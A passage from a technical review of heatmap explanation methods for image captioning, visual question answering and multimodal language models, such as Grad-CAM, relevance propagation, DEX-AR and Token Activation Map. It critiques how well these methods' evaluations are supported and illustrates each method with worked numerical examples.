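The uniform map is also a weak baseline. Guided backpropagation scores 2.32 even though its pictures hardly change with the target, so a map can apparently score that high by marking whatever stands out in the image, regardless of the caption. The evidence that Grad-CAM responds to the particular caption is therefore its improvement over guided backpropagation, from 2.32 to 3.27, which is real but modest.

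The ratio of 6.38 for Guided Grad-CAM may not reflect much additional information either. Guided Grad-CAM is the product of the other two maps, and if their values were unrelated both inside and outside the box, their ratios would multiply too, to about 7.6. So multiplying two maps that each have higher values inside the box is enough to explain the high ratio.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared Grad-CAM++ with Grad-CAM on captions for four randomly chosen images, again with the caption's log-probability as the target. They used a model similar to *Show and Tell*, trained on the captioned photographs of Flickr30k. For "A young girl accompanied by a small plant", Grad-CAM++ highlights the girl and the plant, while Grad-CAM highlights only the girl. In another caption, the model wrongly mentioned pillars, and the Grad-CAM++ map suggests that it mistook colored glasses for them. Grad-CAM++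 also highlights the man in that picture, whom Grad-CAM misses. The researchers repeated the comparison with five other captions per image and again found the Grad-CAM++ maps more complete.

They made this comparison only by eye, and did not cover the plant to see whether the caption became less likely. Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients, so one would expect it to highlight larger areas whether or not the model used them. It also doesn't prevent words from cancelling each other, as in the example of the man and the horse. It discards negative gradients only after summing the gradients of all the words, so if a pattern supports one word but counts more strongly against another, its total gradient is already negative and Grad-CAM++ drops it.

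### Tests on single words

A later, longer version of the Grad-CAM paper adds a test of maps for individual words. Selvaraju and colleagues used the *Show and Tell* model with a convolutional encoder from the Inception family, and human-written captions from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. COCO has outlines of objects in 80 categories, so they matched 830 words to these categories. For example, "child", "man" and "woman" all belong to "person". For each such word in a caption, they computed a Grad-CAM map at that word's step and checked whether the brightest point lay on an object of the right category. It did 30.0% of the time on 1,000 random images.

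The heatmap's brightest point missed the named object in seven cases out of ten. That accuracy is low for a type of model that the paper's introduction calls "often surprisingly good" at finding the relevant regions.

It is unclear whether the maps did better than a fixed guess. The test comes from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), where always pointing at the center of the image scored 27.7% on COCO, and maps for image classifiers scored between 32.5% and 53.8%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 30.0% because they average over categories, allow a margin of 15 pixels, and include every object in the picture, even ones that nobody would mention. People tend to mention large and central objects, so pointing at the center would probably score higher than 27.7% for words from captions.

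A similar experiment supports this suspicion. *Top-down Visual Saliency Guided by Captions* (Ramanishka, Das and colleagues, 2016) makes word maps without gradients for a captioning model that also has no attention mechanism. The model's encoder divides the picture into a grid of 64 locations. The researchers gave the model the features of one location at a time, kept the earlier words fixed, and recorded the log-probability of the word being mapped. The method has no ReLU, so the map for a phrase such as "a small boy" is the sum of its words' log-probabilities at each location, rescaled afterwards.

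One test of the maps used Flickr30k Entities, which has boxes for every noun phrase in its captions. Each map's highest point fell in the correct box for 50.1% of phrases, compared with 49.2% for the center of the image and 26.8% for a random point. The maps did better than the center for animals (69.0% against 59.9%) but worse for people (60.1% against 64.7%) and clothing (36.0% against 39.7%). A captioning model without attention may therefore link some words to the right places, but an average score well above chance can come almost entirely from people centering their subjects in photographs.

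Ramanishka and colleagues also measured how much of a map's total value lies inside the correct box. Their maps reached 47.3%, compared with 32.5% for a uniform map and 38.7% for the attention weights of an earlier captioning model. However, they cropped the images toward the center for this test and did not include a map with a bright center as a baseline.

The 30.0% could have several explanations besides a model that ignores the named object. The last feature maps of the Inception network that Ramanishka and colleagues used measure only 8 by 8, so if the Grad-CAM test used a grid of the same size, many objects would have been too small for it. Rescaling gives even predictable words a bright spot, as Ramanishka and colleagues saw with "a" and "is" in their maps. The people who wrote the captions may also have used words the model would not have chosen.

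A heatmap can miss what a word refers to and still be faithful to the model. In a video that a model captioned "a woman is skating on the snow", Ramanishka and colleagues found that the regions most relevant to "skating" were snow, with little weight on the skier. They suggest that this could explain the wrong verb. Such a map would fail a pointing test, although it may be the most informative kind.

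These results support a weaker claim than the one in the Grad-CAM paper. Caption maps tend to be brighter in the region that the caption describes, but there is no good evidence that the brightest point of a word map usually marks the named object. A single word map is therefore a poor basis for conclusions about grounding unless someone also covers the bright region and checks whether the word changes.

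### Relevance propagation

Grad-CAM also works on captioning models with attention, because the gradient passes through the attention mechanism to the image features. But an image heatmap alone does not show how much a word depends on the image and how much it depends on the earlier words.

*Explain and Improve* (Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the word's logit and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Each neuron divides its share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs contributed 6 and −2 to a neuron's total of 4, and the neuron's share is 1, they receive 1.5 and −0.5. In the convolutional layers, the researchers used a variant that passes shares only to inputs that contributed positively.

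The method gives every pixel and every earlier word a score, which is positive if it supported the word being explained and negative if it counted against it. For "phone", one could see whether most of the support came from "cell" or from the picture. But the method does not trace why the model chose earlier words such as "cell". It also treats the attention weights as constants, so it does not explain why the model gave a region a high weight.

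Sun and colleagues compared LRP with gradient methods and attention weights in two ablation tests on COCO. In the first, they covered the 20 image patches that each method ranked highest for an object word and had the model write a new caption. The word disappeared more often when the patches were chosen by LRP, guided backpropagation or Guided Grad-CAM than when they were chosen by attention weights. Because the model rewrote the whole caption, this test also measures how the image influences the object word through earlier words, which a heatmap for a single word leaves out.

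The second test kept the image and removed the three earlier words with the highest scores. It used only words after the sixth position, so that there was enough earlier text to remove. LRP showed its clearest advantage in the study here, as the probability of the next word fell more often and further than with any other method. The gradient methods did better than removing words at random.

The advantage nearly disappears when the task is to detect hallucinated words, which name objects that are not in the image. Sun and colleagues took 1,027 correct and 715 hallucinated uses of common object words in captions for Flickr30k images, and scored each use with simple statistics of its heatmap. They then measured how often a randomly chosen correct word scored higher than a randomly chosen hallucinated one, where guessing would give 0.5. The best statistic reached 0.602 for LRP and 0.594 for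 Grad-CAM.

In this test, the captioning model's own attention weight on the image does about as well, scoring 0.601 without any explanation method. The model uses the adaptive attention of Lu and colleagues, which at each step divides the weight between the image and a vector that represents the text so far.

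## Explaining an answer to a question about an image

Explaining a caption requires a new target score for each word. Early question-answering models instead pick one answer from a fixed list, scoring the whole list at once, so anyone with access to the model can compute a Grad-CAM map for any answer on the list, whether or not the model chose it.

### From the question to an answer's logit

Selvaraju and colleagues used a public version of the model that Agrawal and colleagues released with their dataset. The model converts the image vector, which has 4,096 numbers, and the question vector, which has 2,048, to 1,024 numbers each, then multiplies them element by element. Further layers turn the product into 1,000 logits, one for each answer the model can give. These 1,000 answers cover about 83% of those that people gave.

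The target score is the logit of the chosen answer, and the gradient runs back from it to the last convolutional layer. The image network never receives the question, so the feature maps are the same whatever someone asks. The question can change the heatmap only through the gradients. To see how, suppose that a single weighted sum follows the multiplication:

y = Σ_d w_d q_d v_d

Here v_d and q_d are the entries of the image and question vectors, and w_d are the weights of the chosen answer. The gradient of that answer's score with respect to v_d is w_d q_d. If q_d is zero, v_d has no influence on the score, and if q_d is negative, the influence of v_d reverses. The map therefore depends on both the question and the answer.

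### The fire hydrant

The best-known example is a photograph of a red fire hydrant with a yellow cap and the question "What color is the firehydrant?". The map for "red" covers the lower, red part of the hydrant, the map for "yellow" covers the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covers the whole hydrant. The model runs exactly the same way each time and only the target score changes, although Selvaraju and colleagues describe the model as "forced to answer" yellow. "Yellow and red" is a separate entry on the list of answers with its own logit, so the method does not guarantee that its map will combine the other two.

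The three maps show that Grad-CAM's heatmap depends on the answer and does not simply mark the hydrant as the most prominent object. They also rule out that the network answered "red" because it failed to detect the yellow cap. Features at the cap raised the logit for "yellow", but not enough to make it the highest.

The maps do not show how close the model came to answering "yellow", because even a very improbable answer can produce a convincing map. In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues added faint noise to a photograph of a dog and a cat until a classifier gave "airliner" a probability above 99.9%. The probability of the dog's breed fell to about 10⁻²⁰, but the Grad-CAM map for that breed still marked the dog. They present this result as a strength of the method.

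Unscaled heatmap values are somewhat more informative than scaled ones. In a test on an image classifier, Selvaraju and colleagues rejected a class if the peak of its map fell below a threshold. Their method correctly located an object or rejected an absent one in 71% of cases, compared with 60% for an older method.

The right target for explaining why the model chose "red" over "yellow" is the "red" logit minus the "yellow" logit. Positive regions of the heatmap then favor "red", and negative regions favor "yellow". If both are weak, the preference probably came from the question. This could happen here, because Agrawal and colleagues list the color of a fire hydrant among the things people can sometimes guess without the picture.

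### Agreement with occlusion maps

Selvaraju and colleagues also compared the maps with occlusion maps, which show how far the score falls when each part of the image is covered in turn. The rank correlation was 0.60 ± 0.038 for Grad-CAM and 0.42 ± 0.038 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM thus ranked the regions roughly by how much covering them lowered the score, which is better evidence of faithfulness than how the hydrant maps look.

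The result may not hold for other models. In the same test on an image classifier, the correlations were only 0.254 and 0.168. Part of Grad-CAM's advantage may also come from its coarse grid, since a map made by covering patches is smooth too, while guided backpropagation produces fine lines. A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the effects, so it can be high even when covering any part of the image barely changes the score. The correlation with the regions people look at, which is a separate measure, was much lower.

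### A model with co-attention

*Hierarchical Question-Image Co-Attention for Visual Question Answering* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2016) presents a model that computes attention weights for both image locations and question words. One version summarizes the question, uses the summary to weight the image locations, then uses the weighted image to weight the words. The model does this separately for single words, phrases of up to three words and the whole question. With image features from a ResNet, the model reached 62.1% accuracy, about four percentage points more than the model of Agrawal and colleagues.

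Selvaraju and colleagues computed maps for a version of the model with a 200-layer ResNet. The maps changed little between most neighboring layers, because most blocks of layers add a correction to their input and pass the sum on. They changed more at the few blocks that shrink the grid. In a 200-layer ResNet trained as a classifier, maps from the last group of blocks located a cat and a dog correctly, but maps from earlier groups did not. The choice of layer within the last group therefore matters little. A bright spot that moves between groups reflects a change in the kind of feature, not a shift in the model's attention.

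Attention also makes averaging the gradients a problem, which the published maps do not address. Averaging loses nothing in the last block of an ordinary ResNet, where the gradients are the same at every location, but with attention they differ. Suppose a feature map has the value 4 at two locations, with attention weights of 0.95 and 0.05, and the score rises by 1 for each unit of the weighted average. If we treat the attention weights as fixed, the gradients are 0.95 and 0.05. Grad-CAM averages them to 0.5 and gives both locations the value 2. HiResCAM, which skips the averaging, gives 3.8 and 0.2. A Grad-CAM map can therefore be bright at locations that the model gave almost no weight.

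### The question's share of the score

An image map does not separate out the part of the score that the question would have produced with almost any picture. Suppose only one feature matters in the simplified formula, with w_d q_d = 1, so the score equals the feature's value. That value is 3 in this photograph and 2.8 in an average one. The gradient is 1 either way, so the map distributes the full 3 over the image and does not show that this photograph added only 0.2.

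The remedy is to replace the image vector with the average over many images and compute the logit again. In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) did this with the same public model, and also paired a real image with an average question. Adding the real question changed about 40% more answers than adding the real image. They also took 263 questions that people had asked about at least 25 images each. The model gave the same answer for at least half of the images on 56% of these questions, and the co-attention model did so on 42%.

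Gradients can also show which words of the question mattered. Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Transparent AI Systems*, measured this in two ways, again with the public model. They computed the gradient of the predicted answer's probability with respect to each word's input vector and used the gradient's magnitude as the word's importance. They also removed one word at a time, leaving the image unchanged, and recorded how much the probability changed. In their examples, "vegetable" mattered most for the answer "broccoli", and "whole" for an answer of "no". Across the validation set, question words such as "what" were the most likely to rank first, followed by adjectives and nouns.

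A model that used the picture properly would also need the word "vegetable", so a high score for that word does not mean that the model guessed. The average-image test shows whether the model needed the picture, since word scores only show which part of the question mattered.

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018), Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues used integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a path from an empty question to the real one. The word scores sum to the difference between the answer's probability with the real question and with the empty one. For "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", a different model correctly answered "very", but few words had high scores. When the researchers replaced "symmetrical" with "spherical", the model still answered "very".

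The scores also predicted which phrases would cause the model to make mistakes. The phrase "in not a lot of words" consists of words that often had high scores, and putting it before every question cut accuracy from 61.1% to 35.5%. Using "answer this" instead cut accuracy only to 55.7%.

Their conclusion that the model relies largely on the image is less convincing. They base it on the model keeping 44.3% of its accuracy when the question is empty. That is an accuracy of about 27%, which is lower than the roughly 30% that Agrawal and colleagues, who built the dataset, got by answering "yes" to every question.

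### Yes or no

For a yes/no question such as "Is there a dog?", the best target is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". This difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so the other 998 answers do not affect it. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out.

| Target score | Dog's cell before ReLU | Sofa's cell before ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| logit for "yes" | 3 | 2 |
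| logit for "no" | −1 | 2 |
| "yes" minus "no" | 4 | 0 |

The map for "yes" alone makes the sofa look like evidence of a dog, but the map for the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores leaves it out. The difference map is best displayed without ReLU and in two colors, because its negative regions are the evidence for "no". Integrated gradients are also additive across answer scores, so the same difference can be attributed to the words of the question.

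Heatmaps for single logits can be misleading when the answers differ, as an example from Selvaraju and colleagues shows. They asked "Is the person riding the waves?" of three versions of the public model with different image networks. Two wrongly answered "no", with maps mainly on the person, and one answered "yes", with a map on the area around the person. The researchers conclude that the first two concentrated on the person and not the waves. But they compared maps for "no" with a map for "yes". If the waves supported "yes" in all three versions, they could have negative values in the maps for "no", which ReLU would remove. Mapping the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit for all three versions would make the maps comparable.

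### Objects that are not there

When the correct answer to "Is there a dog?" is "no", there is no dog to highlight. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) explain how a network can still use the dog's absence. A score can have a positive contribution from something else and a negative connection to a dog feature, so it is high unless a dog appears.

Suppose the logit for "no" is 2 − D, where D is the activation of a dog feature. If the image has no dog, D is zero everywhere. The gradient with respect to D is negative, but Grad-CAM multiplies it by an activation of zero, so the map is blank. If the 2 comes from a feature that responds to grass, the map highlights the grass, which is correct but easy to misread.

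Hesse and colleagues propose keeping the target and changing the image. For this question, that means computing the map for "no" minus "yes" on pictures that contain a dog and looking for negative values on the dog. These would suggest that a dog lowers the score for "no", and so that its absence helps produce that answer. Reversing the sign of the gradients makes the same region bright. Because gradients are noisy, it also helps to paste a clearly visible dog into the original picture. If the answer stays "no", it did not depend on the dog's absence.

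Hesse and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers, not on question answering. For each feature in the last layer of a ResNet-50, they took the images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. A random patch lowered the average activation from 0.18 to 0.16, while a patch chosen because it suppressed the feature lowered it to 0.03.

In multimodal language models, part of the evidence for the answer "no" may be in the question's tokens, where an image heatmap cannot show it. In *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered 95.2% of their questions when the answer was "yes" but only 48.0% when it was "no". They also found neurons that respond at a word in the question, such as "dog", when the image contains nothing to match it. Switching off 900 of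 these neurons, about 0.26% of the total, lowered accuracy on the "no" questions to 41.5%, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect.

Newer systems still have trouble recognizing when something is absent from an image. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) reports that models often describe an essential part of an object as visible after someone has edited it out. In *Grounding the Ungroundable*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) added a second model that checks whether the object is there without seeing the first model's answer. On a benchmark where 27% of questions are about something absent, their system scored 54.65, compared with 45.53 for the best published system, and most of the gain came from those questions.

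### Counts

The answer "3" to "How many dogs are there?" means that there are at least three dogs and no more than three. Explaining these two claims requires different targets. For the first, the target is the logit for "3" minus the logit for "2", and the heatmap should be positive on all three dogs. For the second, the target is the logit for "3" minus the logit for "4". The absence of a fourth dog favors "3" over "4", so the heatmap may be blank or negative on the three dogs, and one has to test the second claim by adding a dog to the image.

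Another possible target is the expected count, which is the average of the number answers weighted by their probabilities. Its map shows which regions raise the expected count, whichever number the model ranks highest. But like the map for a probability, it becomes very weak when the model is nearly certain.

Two dogs standing close together can share one cell of the grid, so the number of bright spots may not match the model's count. A better way to check whether the model counts the dogs is to cover each of the three separately. If it does count them, it should answer "2" every time.

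The early models probably did little counting. In the simplest models that Agrawal and colleagues built, adding the image lowered accuracy on "how many" questions from 43.8% to 40.3%. Adding the image to their best model raised accuracy on number questions by only about two percentage points, and the model did particularly badly when the correct answer was five or more. For these models, it makes sense to run the average-image test before interpreting a heatmap for a counting question.

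## Explaining one generated token in a transformer

In a convolutional network, the last layer with a spatial layout is usually the best place to compute a heatmap. But in a multimodal language model, where image patches and words share one sequence, a heatmap computed at the final layer is always blank.

### Image patches and words in one sequence

Suppose LLaVA-1.5 answers the question about the bananas. Its sequence contains 576 visual tokens, one for each patch in a 24-by-24 grid, followed by the question and the answer so far. Each token has a state, a long vector that every layer updates.

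Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. A head computes a value vector vₚ for every token p and a weight Aᵣₚ that sets how much token r draws on token p. The head's output for token r is a weighted sum:

oᵣ = Σₚ Aᵣₚ vₚ

A head's attention weights form a matrix, with a row for each token r that receives information and a column for each token that supplies it. The weights in each row add up to one. The layer combines the outputs of its heads and adds the result to r's state, and then a small network processes each token's state separately.

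Most of these models use causal attention, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The visual tokens come before the question, so their states cannot depend on the question or the answer. As Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026) point out in *DEX-AR*, these states stay the same while the model writes its answer. PaliGemma, one of the models they study, instead lets the image and the prompt attend to each other.

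The question comes after the image, so the token for "bananas" can take in information from the banana patches and pass it on. The image can therefore influence the answer directly or through the words of the question.

### Why the final layer gives a blank map

To choose the next word, the model uses only the state of the last token in the sequence. Write hᵢᴸ for the state of token i after the final layer L, and r for the last token. The logit of a word c is then

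y_c = w_c · norm(hᵣᴸ)

where w_c is the vector of output weights for that word and norm rescales a token's state without using any other token. No visual token appears in this formula, so for every visual token i

∂y_c/∂hᵢᴸ = 0

The gradient of the generated token's score with respect to the visual tokens' final states is exactly zero, however much the model used the image. The model computes these states but doesn't use them to produce the token.

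Grad-CAM treats the k-th number in every visual token as the k-th feature map. At this layer, the gradients it averages are all zero, so every weight is zero and the heatmap is blank. If a program produces a heatmap from this layer that isn't blank, it must have differentiated something other than the logit of the generated word.

One layer earlier, the gradient is generally not zero, because the last token's final state depends on the final layer's attention over the states from that earlier layer. A visual token influences the result through its value vector and through its effect on the attention weight Aᵣᵢ. One can therefore get a usable gradient by differentiating with respect to either the visual tokens at an earlier layer or the attention weights.

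It is also easy to pick the wrong position in the sequence. A token's logit is computed at the position before it, so explaining the third token of an answer requires the output at the second. With causal attention, a single forward pass over the finished answer gives the logits for all its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it, but each token needs its own backward pass.

Bousselham and colleagues include a version of Grad-CAM that uses the visual tokens at an earlier layer. It multiplies each number in a visual token by its gradient, sets negative products to zero and adds up the rest. This version is closer to HiResCAM than to the original Grad-CAM because it does not average the gradients over locations. That probably makes it better suited to models with attention.

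The choice of layer involves a compromise. Visual tokens no longer represent their own patches late in the network. They match their patches better in early layers, but a gradient taken there is a linear approximation of nearly the whole language model.

### From attention weights to attention gradients

The last token's row of an attention matrix has one weight for each patch, so it can be displayed as a heatmap. The model computes these weights before it chooses a word. Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026) note in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* that all candidate words therefore share the same weights. For example, the raw attention map for "yellow" is identical to the one for "green". The map also leaves out what the value vectors contain, and it is a weak predictor of how covering part of the picture affects the output.

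Bousselham and colleagues show that raw attention maps can also highlight empty background. The maps in their examples have bright spots on blank walls and in corners, where the gradient for the generated word is close to zero. This happens because vision transformers use some background patches to store information about the whole image, and these patches can have high attention weights.

The gradient with respect to an attention weight supplies the missing connection to the word. If gᵣ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the head's output oᵣ, then the weighted sum above gives

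∂y/∂Aᵣₚ = gᵣ · vₚ

The dot product gᵣ · vₚ is large when patch p's value vector pushes the logit up. Multiplying it by the attention weight Aᵣₚ gives Aᵣₚ(gᵣ · vₚ), which estimates how much the head's use of that patch added to the logit.

Suppose one head draws on three tokens to produce "yellow".

| Token | Attention weight | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| banana patch | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
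| crate patch | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| the word "color" | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |

Raw attention would highlight the crate, although information from the crate lowered the score for "yellow". The product correctly ranks the banana patch first.

### Accumulating relevance across layers

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) turned this product into a general method in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. The method works as follows for a model with one shared sequence.

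1. Run the model forward and store every head's attention matrix A in every layer.
2. Backpropagate from the target score to obtain a gradient ∇A for each matrix.
3. Multiply each matrix by its gradient cell by cell, replace negative products with zero, and average over the heads of the layer.
4. Start with a relevance matrix R in which each token is relevant only to itself. Going from the first layer to the last, update R with each layer's averaged matrix.
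5. Take the last token's row of R, keep the columns of the visual tokens, and arrange them in a grid.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are:

Ā = average over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

R ← R + Ā R

Attention weights are never negative, so step 3 amounts to multiplying each matrix by the positive part of its gradient. The R on the right of the update stands for the residual connection, which carries each token's previous state forward unchanged.

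The product Ā R tracks information that reaches the answer through other tokens. Suppose the word "bananas" draws on a banana patch in layer 1, with a value of 0.5 in Ā. In layer 2, the last token draws on "bananas" with 0.4 and directly on the patch with 0.1. The relevance of the patch to the last token is then

0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3

Two thirds of it arrived by way of the word. A map based only on the last token's own attention would show 0.1.

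The accumulation is a reasonable heuristic for ranking patches, but its values have no exact meaning. The 0.3, for example, is not a share of the logit, because the gradient in layer 1 already includes the effect of what layer 2 does with the information, and the update then multiplies it by layer 2's relevance again. The method also discards negative products from the start, so it cannot show which patches counted against a word.

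Small changes in the order of operations also matter. Chefer and colleagues remove negative products in each head before averaging. Bousselham and colleagues, who adapted the method to generated text, add up the heads before removing negatives. If one head contributes 3 and another −3, the original method gives 1.5 and the adaptation gives 0. Reports of such maps should therefore state the formula as well as the method's name.

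Some older models keep image and text in separate streams that attend to each other. For these, Chefer and colleagues maintain four relevance matrices, two within the streams and two between them. The matrices between streams start at zero because no information has crossed yet. When information crosses, the update accounts for earlier mixing within each stream. The method first rescales the within-stream matrices, because multiplying by gradients tends to make their values small compared with a token's relevance to itself.

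Cascone and colleagues offer an exact alternative called MALT. It multiplies the same attention weights and value vectors, but replaces the gradient with a direction chosen so that the contributions, together with a few terms that belong to no input, add up to the logit. They use it on models that process video and sound, and sum the contributions by source instead of drawing heatmaps. MALT is exact only because it holds the attention weights and some other quantities fixed, so a contribution may not equal the effect of removing its source.

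### The simpler form in ALBEF

A widely used variant applies Grad-CAM to the attention of a single layer and skips the accumulation. Li, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021) used it in *Align before Fuse* to explain ALBEF, a model that encodes images and text separately, then combines them in a six-layer multimodal encoder. In this encoder, each text token attends to the image patches through cross-attention. The attention maps of the heads replace the feature maps that Grad-CAM normally uses.

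The target score is the model's estimate of whether a text matches a picture. The researchers computed the gradient of this score with respect to the cross-attention weights in the third layer, which they describe as specialized in grounding. Each text token has its own row of weights, so one backward pass produces a map for every word in a text such as "girl with black tank". They also made maps for a version of the model that answers questions.

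The sixth and final layer would not have worked for these word maps, because the matching score uses only that layer's output for a special summary token. The cross-attention rows of all other tokens in that layer therefore have a gradient of zero. The middle layer may well have given the best-looking maps, but the zero gradients made some earlier layer necessary regardless.

These word maps also depend on someone supplying the whole text, so the map for "tank" shows where that token's use of the image raised the matching score, not why a model would write "tank". *Coarse-to-Fine Vision-Language Pre-training with Fusion in the Backbone* (2022) uses similar maps for each token of a caption and reports that words and regions line up correctly "for some examples". That modest claim is appropriate for a handful of pictures.

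### DEX-AR: a logit at every layer

Bousselham and colleagues designed DEX-AR for models that generate their answers token by token. It computes the heatmap for one generated token in five steps.

1. At every layer, apply the model's output weights to the last token's state, as if that layer were the final one. This gives a provisional logit for the generated token at each layer.
2. Differentiate each provisional logit with respect to the attention weights of its own layer.
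3. Keep the last token's row, and separate the gradients for visual tokens from those for text tokens.
4. For each head, subtract the largest text gradient from the largest visual gradient. The difference is the head's weight, or zero if it is negative.
5. Multiply each head's visual gradients, without their negative values, by the head's weight. Add up the results over all heads and layers, and arrange them in a grid.

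For head n in layer l, with the gradients taken from the last token's row, the weight is:

wₗₙ = (largest visual gradient − largest text gradient)⁺

Suppose one head has visual gradients of 0.8 and 0.1 on two patches, and its largest text gradient is 0.3. Its weight is 0.5, so it adds 0.40 and 0.05 to the map. A second head has visual gradients of 0.4 and 0.6, but its largest text gradient is 0.9, so it adds nothing.

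DEX-AR uses the largest gradient because an average would favor heads that respond to large regions. A tennis ball covers few patches, so averaging over the whole picture would nearly erase its strong gradients but not those of the sky. For models with cross-attention, such as Florence-2, DEX-AR applies the same steps to the cross-attention weights.

Step 3 discards nothing because a provisional logit depends on its own layer's attention only through the last token's row, so all other rows have zero gradients. The map therefore shows only the information that the last token received directly from the visual tokens. In the "bananas" example, it would miss the information that came through that word. Cascone and colleagues warn of the same limitation in their own method, since a word generated earlier may pass on information from the image or the sound.

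The provisional logits raise a second doubt, because only the final layer's logit produced the word. Later layers can overturn what an earlier layer seems to favor, yet DEX-AR would still add the earlier layer's gradients to the map. Bousselham and colleagues found that using all layers made the maps match objects better, but this shows only that the maps became more plausible.

DEX-AR also leaves out the attention weight. Suppose one patch has a weight of 0.001 and a gradient of 4, and another has a weight of 0.4 and a gradient of 3. DEX-AR ranks the first patch higher, although it contributed only 0.004 (weight times gradient) and the second contributed 1.2. The map marks patches that would raise the score if the head attended to them more, even if the head hardly used them. Bousselham and colleagues also tested a version that multiplies the gradient by the attention weight, but that version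 has no head weights, so comparing it with DEX-AR does not isolate the effect of the attention weight.

This makes some of their own examples hard to interpret. For "train", LLaVA's map highlights the tracks, and for boats, all the models' maps highlight water and sky. The researchers suggest that the models learned to rely on these surroundings. That is plausible, but a map that overstates unused patches could look the same, and the only way to tell the two explanations apart is to cover the tracks.

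### Token Activation Map: scoring the visual tokens directly

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoid gradients altogether in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*. Their method, usually shortened to TAM, takes the final state of each visual token and scores it with the output weights of the word it is explaining:

aᵢ = (w_c · hᵢᴸ)⁺

In effect, it measures how strongly the model would favor "fork" if it had to write a word at the position of patch i. This is a readout of the visual tokens, not a gradient of the logit that produced the word. That gradient is zero at these states, as shown above.

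Replacing the final states of all visual tokens with random numbers would turn the TAM map into noise but leave the model's answer unchanged, because no later calculation uses those states. They can still be informative, since they come from the same earlier states that the model used to produce the answer. But this connection is indirect and has to be tested by changing the image.

A TAM map for "yellow" that is bright over the bananas therefore shows that the word can be recovered from the image tokens there, but the model may still have taken its answer from the question. Of the methods in this section, TAM is the least able to separate grounding from a language prior by itself.

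The raw map for a word is also the same wherever the word occurs in an answer. Bousselham and colleagues give the example "A gray cat is sitting next to an orange cat". The visual tokens and output weights are the same for both occurrences of "cat", so the raw maps are identical. The last token's attention changes between the two occurrences, which lets DEX-AR highlight a different cat each time.

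Li, Wang and colleagues treat Grad-CAM as equivalent to class activation mapping in these models, reasoning that the gradient is just the output weights. This is true when the target is the score aᵢ at a visual token, but not when it is the logit of the generated word. Their "Grad-CAM" results therefore apply only to this readout and do not show how well a gradient of the answer would perform.

TAM requires no backward pass and can score any word in the vocabulary. It also works with fast attention software such as FlashAttention, which does not return the attention weights that Chefer's method and DEX-AR need.

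### When "plate" leaks into "fork"

Raw readouts of related words tend to overlap. In an example from Qwen2-VL-2B, a caption mentions a plate and then a fork, and the map for "fork" also highlights the plate. Li, Wang and colleagues call this context interference. They found that the more closely related two words were, the more similar their maps were. For the most closely related pairs, the correlation between relatedness and map distance was −0.36, so the tendency is clear but far from universal.

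TAM removes the overlap by subtraction. It averages the maps of the words in the prompt and in the answer so far, giving more weight to words whose states score highly for "fork". It excludes earlier occurrences of "fork" itself. If A is the map for "fork" and E is the averaged context map, the method finds the multiple s of E that comes closest to A and subtracts it:

s = (A · E)/(E · E)

new map = (A − sE)⁺

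Suppose the map for "fork" is 3 on the plate and 4 on the fork, and the context map is 4 on the plate and 1 on the fork. Then s = 16/17, or about 0.94. Subtracting s times the context map leaves −0.76 on the plate, which is set to zero, and 3.06 on the fork.

With causal attention, writing "plate" cannot change the raw map for "fork", because the visual tokens come before both words and cannot change in response to them. The word "interference" is therefore misleading. The overlap must come from the visual tokens and the output weights, perhaps because "fork" can be recovered from patches that show a plate.

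Li, Wang and colleagues support their causal account with a placebo test. Replacing a word's map with the map of a random earlier word made the match with the named object much worse. This shows that the maps contain information about their own words, but not that earlier words disturb later ones.

The subtraction also makes the result depend on word order. The map for "fork" loses its overlap with the plate in "a plate and a fork" but keeps it in "a fork and a plate", where the method processes "fork" first. When two words refer to the same region, subtraction can remove real evidence. If the map for "red" is 1 and 4 on two patches and the map for "bus" is 2 and 8, then s = 2 and nothing remains for "bus".

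Finally, TAM filters out isolated bright spots, which are common in these maps. It sorts the nine values in each three-by-three window and takes an average that gives the median the most weight. This keeps more of the weaker responses than a plain median would. But the filter treats a lone bright token as noise, so it also dims an object small enough to fit into one token. Bousselham and colleagues object that such smoothing imposes a structure that the model's calculation may not have.

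### Averaging over several grids

*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) refines this approach. Its method, ERCR, addresses a problem caused by the fixed grid of visual tokens. If an umbrella lies across several patches, the readout may be high in one and low in its neighbors, and a slightly different grid would divide the umbrella differently.

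ERCR processes the image at full size, three quarters size and half size. A visual token that covers 28 by 28 pixels at full size covers about 37 by 37 pixels of the original at three quarters size and 56 by 56 at half size, so the token boundaries fall in different places. The method scores the same word in each version, maps the results back onto the original image, rescales each map and averages them. The model writes its answer only once, for the original image.

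Averaging favors regions that score highly at every size and weakens peaks that appear at only one. But each map is rescaled first, so a version in which the word is barely recoverable counts as much as one in which it stands out. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that occur at all three sizes.

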